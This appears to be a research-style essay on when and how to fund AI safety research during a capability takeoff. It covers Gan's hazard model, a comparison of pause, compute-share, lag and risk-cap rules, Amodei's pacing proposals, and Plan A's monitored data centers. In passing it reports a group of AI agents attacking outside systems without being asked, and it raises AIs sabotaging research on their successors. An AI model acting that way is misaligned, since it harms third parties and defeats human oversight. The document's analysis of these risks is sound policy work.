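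Steps that take a fixed time matter even when the exponents are the same. A capabilities agenda with no such steps that would take 10,000 people ten years would take the other 940,000 AI researchers about a year. If AI labor became ten times cheaper, that agenda would take four months, while the safety agenda would only go from 3.0 years to 2.3. Safety would then take seven times as long as capabilities, up from three times. In practice, capabilities research has waits too, such as long training runs, so cheaper labor favors whichever field has less waiting.

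### Spend now or wait for cheaper labor?

A company can postpone safety research, although it can't store chip time. It could use most of its chips to serve customers or improve capabilities now and give safety a larger share later, when better software will let the same chips run more AI researchers.

Falling prices favor spending most of a safety budget later, but not all of it. Suppose a company will spend a fixed sum on AI safety labor over two years, and the labor costs 4.6 times less in the second year, as happened with the best-value open models on a science benchmark. If each year's progress scales with labor to the power 0.5, spending everything in the second year buys 4.6 times the labor but yields only 2.1 times the progress of spending everything in the first. An even split yields 2.2 times the progress, and the best split, 18% in the first year and 82% in the second, yields 2.4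 times.

Another reason to wait is that researchers may learn more from later models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models weren't capable of much deception or coherent action. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By contrast, he argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

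Early research, however, can protect every model that comes after it. Steps that take a fixed time also have to start early, because adding cheap labor later won't shorten them. And a company may not keep a promise to spend later, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found.

### A model of safety research during takeoff

An economist at Texas A&M University, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model that can weigh these considerations. It follows one company through takeoff. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can do all of the company's coding, to 1, when it beats top experts at virtually all mental work. The company's compute, K, quadruples every year, and the company divides it among customers, capabilities research (share x) and safety research (share s). With time in months, the main equations are:

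> growth in capability = φ × (x × K)^0.5
>
> growth in safety knowledge = 0.086 × a × [0.5 + 0.5 × (s ÷ 0.05)^0.5]
>
> hazard = (h + k × growth in capability) × e^(−S)

The hazard is the monthly rate at which people irreversibly lose control of AI. It comes from running the current model (h), which adds danger every month the model exists, and from moving to a stronger model (k), which adds danger with each step, however long the step takes. Both rise with capability and fall with safety knowledge (S). Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. As AI improves, φ rises tenfold, because better models do research faster.

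At full speed, the company gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Takeoff then lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when capability rises through the upper half of its range.

Gan treats a, the productivity of safety research, as the main unknown. At a = 1, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Returns to a larger share diminish quickly. A share of 25% makes learning 1.6 times as fast, and even 100% makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

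### Learning first

Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both that the monthly hazard stays under a ceiling and that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents the time before a foreign rival would catch up. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. With all compute on safety and a = 1, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs a little over 17 months of full-time learning. It has 30 months, including the year of delay, but it also has to develop the AI in that time.

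Under the proposed solution, the company spends the first 12 months putting all its compute into safety research and does not advance capabilities. By the end of that year it has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original capabilities path, exactly a year late, with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The other 87.5% can go to safety research.

This plan keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan estimates. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. The 75% for full speed assumes a = 1, where the plan leaves a risk of 2%. If productivity is below 0.57 times that estimate, no plan can keep both promises. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any plan can.

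Under the stricter plan, customers get no service for 30 months and lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years. A looser plan spends 7.5 months on safety alone, then gives 21% of compute to capabilities, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. It reduces customers' five-year loss to about 4%. At a = 1, the looser plan also leaves an 8% risk.

### Where the numbers come from

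Gan calibrated the model to judgments that forecasters at the AI Futures Project offered only as an example. They supposed that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75% risk, and that good safety regulation could cut it to about 40% without losing the lead over China. To estimate the productivity of safety research from these figures, Gan treated the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in compute and the usual 5% safety share.

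At 8.3% a month, a year of research removes about 64% of later hazard. The total hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.49, and waiting adds 0.02, for a total of 0.51 and a risk of 1 − e^(−0.51), or 40%. The 8.3% is therefore the rate chosen so that an extra year lowers the risk by 35 percentage points. If the forecasters overestimate how much extra time helps, the 8.3% is too high as well. Gan states that the inputs are judgments rather than estimates. A lower starting risk wouldn't change how productive safety research has to be, because the ceiling would fall in proportion.

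Some of the assumptions favor learning first. One is that knowledge gained from early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises, the plan no longer meets its commitments, even at a = 1. Another is that compute keeps quadrupling whatever the company does. That is hard to believe if the company goes 30 months without customers, because customers help pay for the chips.

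The third assumption is that capabilities research speeds up with the amount of compute, while safety research depends only on its share of compute. Over a full-speed takeoff in the model, capabilities research becomes 28 times as fast and safety research doesn't speed up. This is a pessimistic view of automated alignment research. Over 18 months, eightfold growth in compute and threefold yearly gains from better software would give safety teams about 42 times the AI labor. If their research speed scaled with AI labor at an exponent of 0.5, they would work about six times as fast by the end.

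Gan tests a milder version, in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. The company takes a single 12-month pause and moves its capabilities compute to safety. If early knowledge keeps its value, the best time to pause is still the beginning, and the pause cuts the risk by about 60 percentage points. If half the knowledge is also lost along the way, the best time is month 9, but waiting until then cuts the risk by only three more points. Sixfold growth might favor a later pause more strongly.

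Pausing late is also a problem because, by month 16, the current model is so dangerous that an extra month of research at the usual safety share adds more risk than it removes.

### Comparing the rules

AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to slow AI development, one of which sets a minimum safety share of compute:

- A pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
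- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety, leaving 5% for capabilities research.
- A lag on the models used for AI research, so that companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The table compares versions of these rules in the model. Gan adjusted the settings so that each rule except the safety floor delays development by up to a year. For example, the minimum shares leave 7.7% for capabilities, and the lag is 21 months. The last column assumes that safety research achieves nothing. Gan reports about half of the figures, and the rest follow from the same equations.

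| Rule | Longest delay | Risk at a = 1 | Risk at a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% | 75% |
| Safety floor: 25% for safety, with the increase taken from customers | None | 46% | 75% |
| Minimum shares: 25% for safety, 67% for customers | 12 months | 16% | 80% |
| Early 12-month pause, with capabilities compute moved to safety | 12 months | 20% | 70% |
| Lag of 21 months on the models used for research | 12 months | 68% | 92% |
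| Hazard ceiling, with the company slowing only when it has to | 12 months | 64% | Development never finishes |
| A year of safety research first, then the original path | 12 months | 2% | 76% |

In this model, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% greatly lowers the risk even with no delay, because the research has 18 months to accumulate. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it much further. The lag reduces risk only a little because it leaves the safety share at 5% and slows development mostly near the end, when the AI systems are most dangerous to keep running.

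The ceiling alone leaves a risk of 64%, while learning first stays under the same ceiling and leaves a risk of 2%. The difference comes from what the company does before it reaches the ceiling. If it goes at full speed, it reaches the ceiling after 13 months, with a total hazard of about 0.2. It then spends 17 months at the limit, which adds 0.83. A cap on monthly risk therefore doesn't by itself make a company do safety research early.

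If safety research achieves nothing, delay can make things worse, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. The early pause still helps slightly, because compute accumulates while the company waits and later lets it move through the most dangerous levels faster. This assumes that a faster step is no more dangerous than a slow one. If rushing is itself dangerous, the extra compute could make a pause do more harm than good.

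Gan also compared the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lowered the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points, and the pause with safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. The other two rules raised the risk under some assumptions and lowered it under others. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 24-point increase to a 74-point decrease, and the lag's from a 12-point increase to a 36-point decrease.

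### What the rules would be like in practice

AI Futures Project ranks the rules differently. It thinks a well-run cap on risk would be best, and it criticizes fixed shares of compute because most of the extra time they provide comes early in takeoff. It would rather slow down late, when the danger is greater and smarter AIs can do more of the alignment research. In Gan's model, too, delaying late is worthwhile if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. The disagreement is therefore largely about how useful AI labor will be for alignment, and how soon.

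A cap on risk would also reward choices that a compute rule ignores, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or using a safer but less efficient design. But someone would have to estimate the risk, and companies would press the assessors for lower estimates. The cap might also do little for long-term alignment research, because a company could meet it by keeping its current models under control.

Minimum shares are easier to check, except that safety and capabilities research are hard to tell apart. To address this, AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used the compute for capabilities would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the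 research less relevant. AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5% and raise it to 25% once the rules worked.

The lag delays the moment when an AI is capable enough to sabotage the research that produces its successor, an advantage that the model leaves out. But unless safety work is exempt, the lag would also deny alignment teams the best AI researchers. AI Futures Project would like such an exemption but worries that companies would abuse it.

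A pause in which all compute goes to customers is the simplest rule to enforce, but the forecasters see it mainly as a stopgap. During the pause, people could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies could stockpile training data for later.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei calls for "pacing", or slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. In the September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two for alignment work, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

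Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Safety and security teams can use a new model during that time, so they briefly have better AI labor than the capabilities teams.

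Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If the delay were a complete pause in Gan's scenario, six weeks of research at the usual share would remove about 11% of later hazard. The real benefit is probably smaller, because Anthropic is still doing other capabilities research and its competitors haven't stopped.

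The company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier. None of the steps Parekh lists sets a minimum share of compute or AI labor for safety. If AI does more of the research over time, moving people will change the balance between capabilities and safety less than moving chips would.

Critics object to pacing for different reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should be trusted to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. This is a good argument against voluntary limits, but a weaker one against a law that also binds Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.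 If that is right, the example Anthropic sets for other companies doesn't make up for racing them.

### How much time is there to spend?

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. In a ChinaTalk interview before the pacing essays, Amodei accepted this as an argument against the US slowing down alone. He suggested using export controls to build a lead and then spending part of it on safety, perhaps six months of a two-year lead. According to Parekh, Amodei now thinks US labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. The same share of that lead, a quarter, would be between six weeks and three months.

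AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but thinks the US could delay for longer than that without losing its lead. Chinese companies learn partly by training on the outputs of American models and using American methods, so they would slow down too if the US did. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. It adds that poor security at US companies weakens the case for racing, because China could steal an advanced model soon after an American company trained it.

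A one-year delay isn't enough to complete the 10,000 researcher-year agenda at a 6% safety share, because the agenda needs three years and an 18-month takeoff plus the delay allows only 2.5. At a 25% share, the agenda just fits within the 2.5 years, but it wouldn't fit within the 18-month takeoff alone.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, is more cautious about slowing down. In its 2026 report on automated AI research, it finds good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work, but limited evidence that this is speeding up AI progress in general. Slowing down could delay medical treatments and economic growth. IFP therefore proposes that the government first define which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work.

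Under that plan, the freed resources could go to alignment, protecting society against AI-related threats, or spreading existing AI more widely. IFP doesn't specify how much would go to each, so a company might meet the goal by serving more customers without giving safety any more compute. In Gan's model, safety research continues at half its usual speed when all the compute goes to serving customers, because the company still learns from the models it runs. An advantage of the proposal is that little would be lost if the dangerous capabilities never arrive.

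### Plan A and longer delays

An agreement between the US and China could allow much more time. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes Plan A, which is what its forecasters think governments should do. In the scenario, Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two countries would find an estimated 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. They would set a limit on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they would stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant people and put billions of AIs to work on alignment. Since nobody could be sure these AIs were aligned, safety would depend mainly on keeping them in secure data centers under constant monitoring.

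Plan A postpones most of the alignment work until AI labor is very good and very cheap, then holds capabilities fixed while the AIs do it. The AIs could supply tens of billions of researcher-years, about a million times what the 10,000 researcher-year agenda needs. With that much labor, almost all the remaining time would go to steps that can't be sped up. The plan allows about ten years for the work, and having that time may help more than having the last few billion AIs.

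It also limits how long the countries can wait. Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons for hurrying: the agreement might collapse, a country could use its hidden 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups do the same.

One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement doubted the plan's assumption that political leaders will soon accept that superintelligence is coming and that it depends on relations with China. The reader argued that leaders who believed this would probably take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands. The 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also describes international limits as the hard part, but warns against ruling them out, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

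In a discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, another reader objected that controlling large data centers isn't enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on ordinary hardware. The reader wanted to restrict the spread of research as well. Someone replied that Plan A is already meant to slow algorithmic progress. Restricting what researchers can say would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

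A participant who had worked on the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of chips, and estimated that this could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Fewer chips would also mean fewer AI alignment researchers. With a tenth of the chips, the 10,000 researcher-year agenda would have 6,000 AI researchers instead of 60,000 and would take 5.0 years instead of 3.0. If the restriction delayed superintelligence by 15 years, the two extra years of research would be small by comparison.
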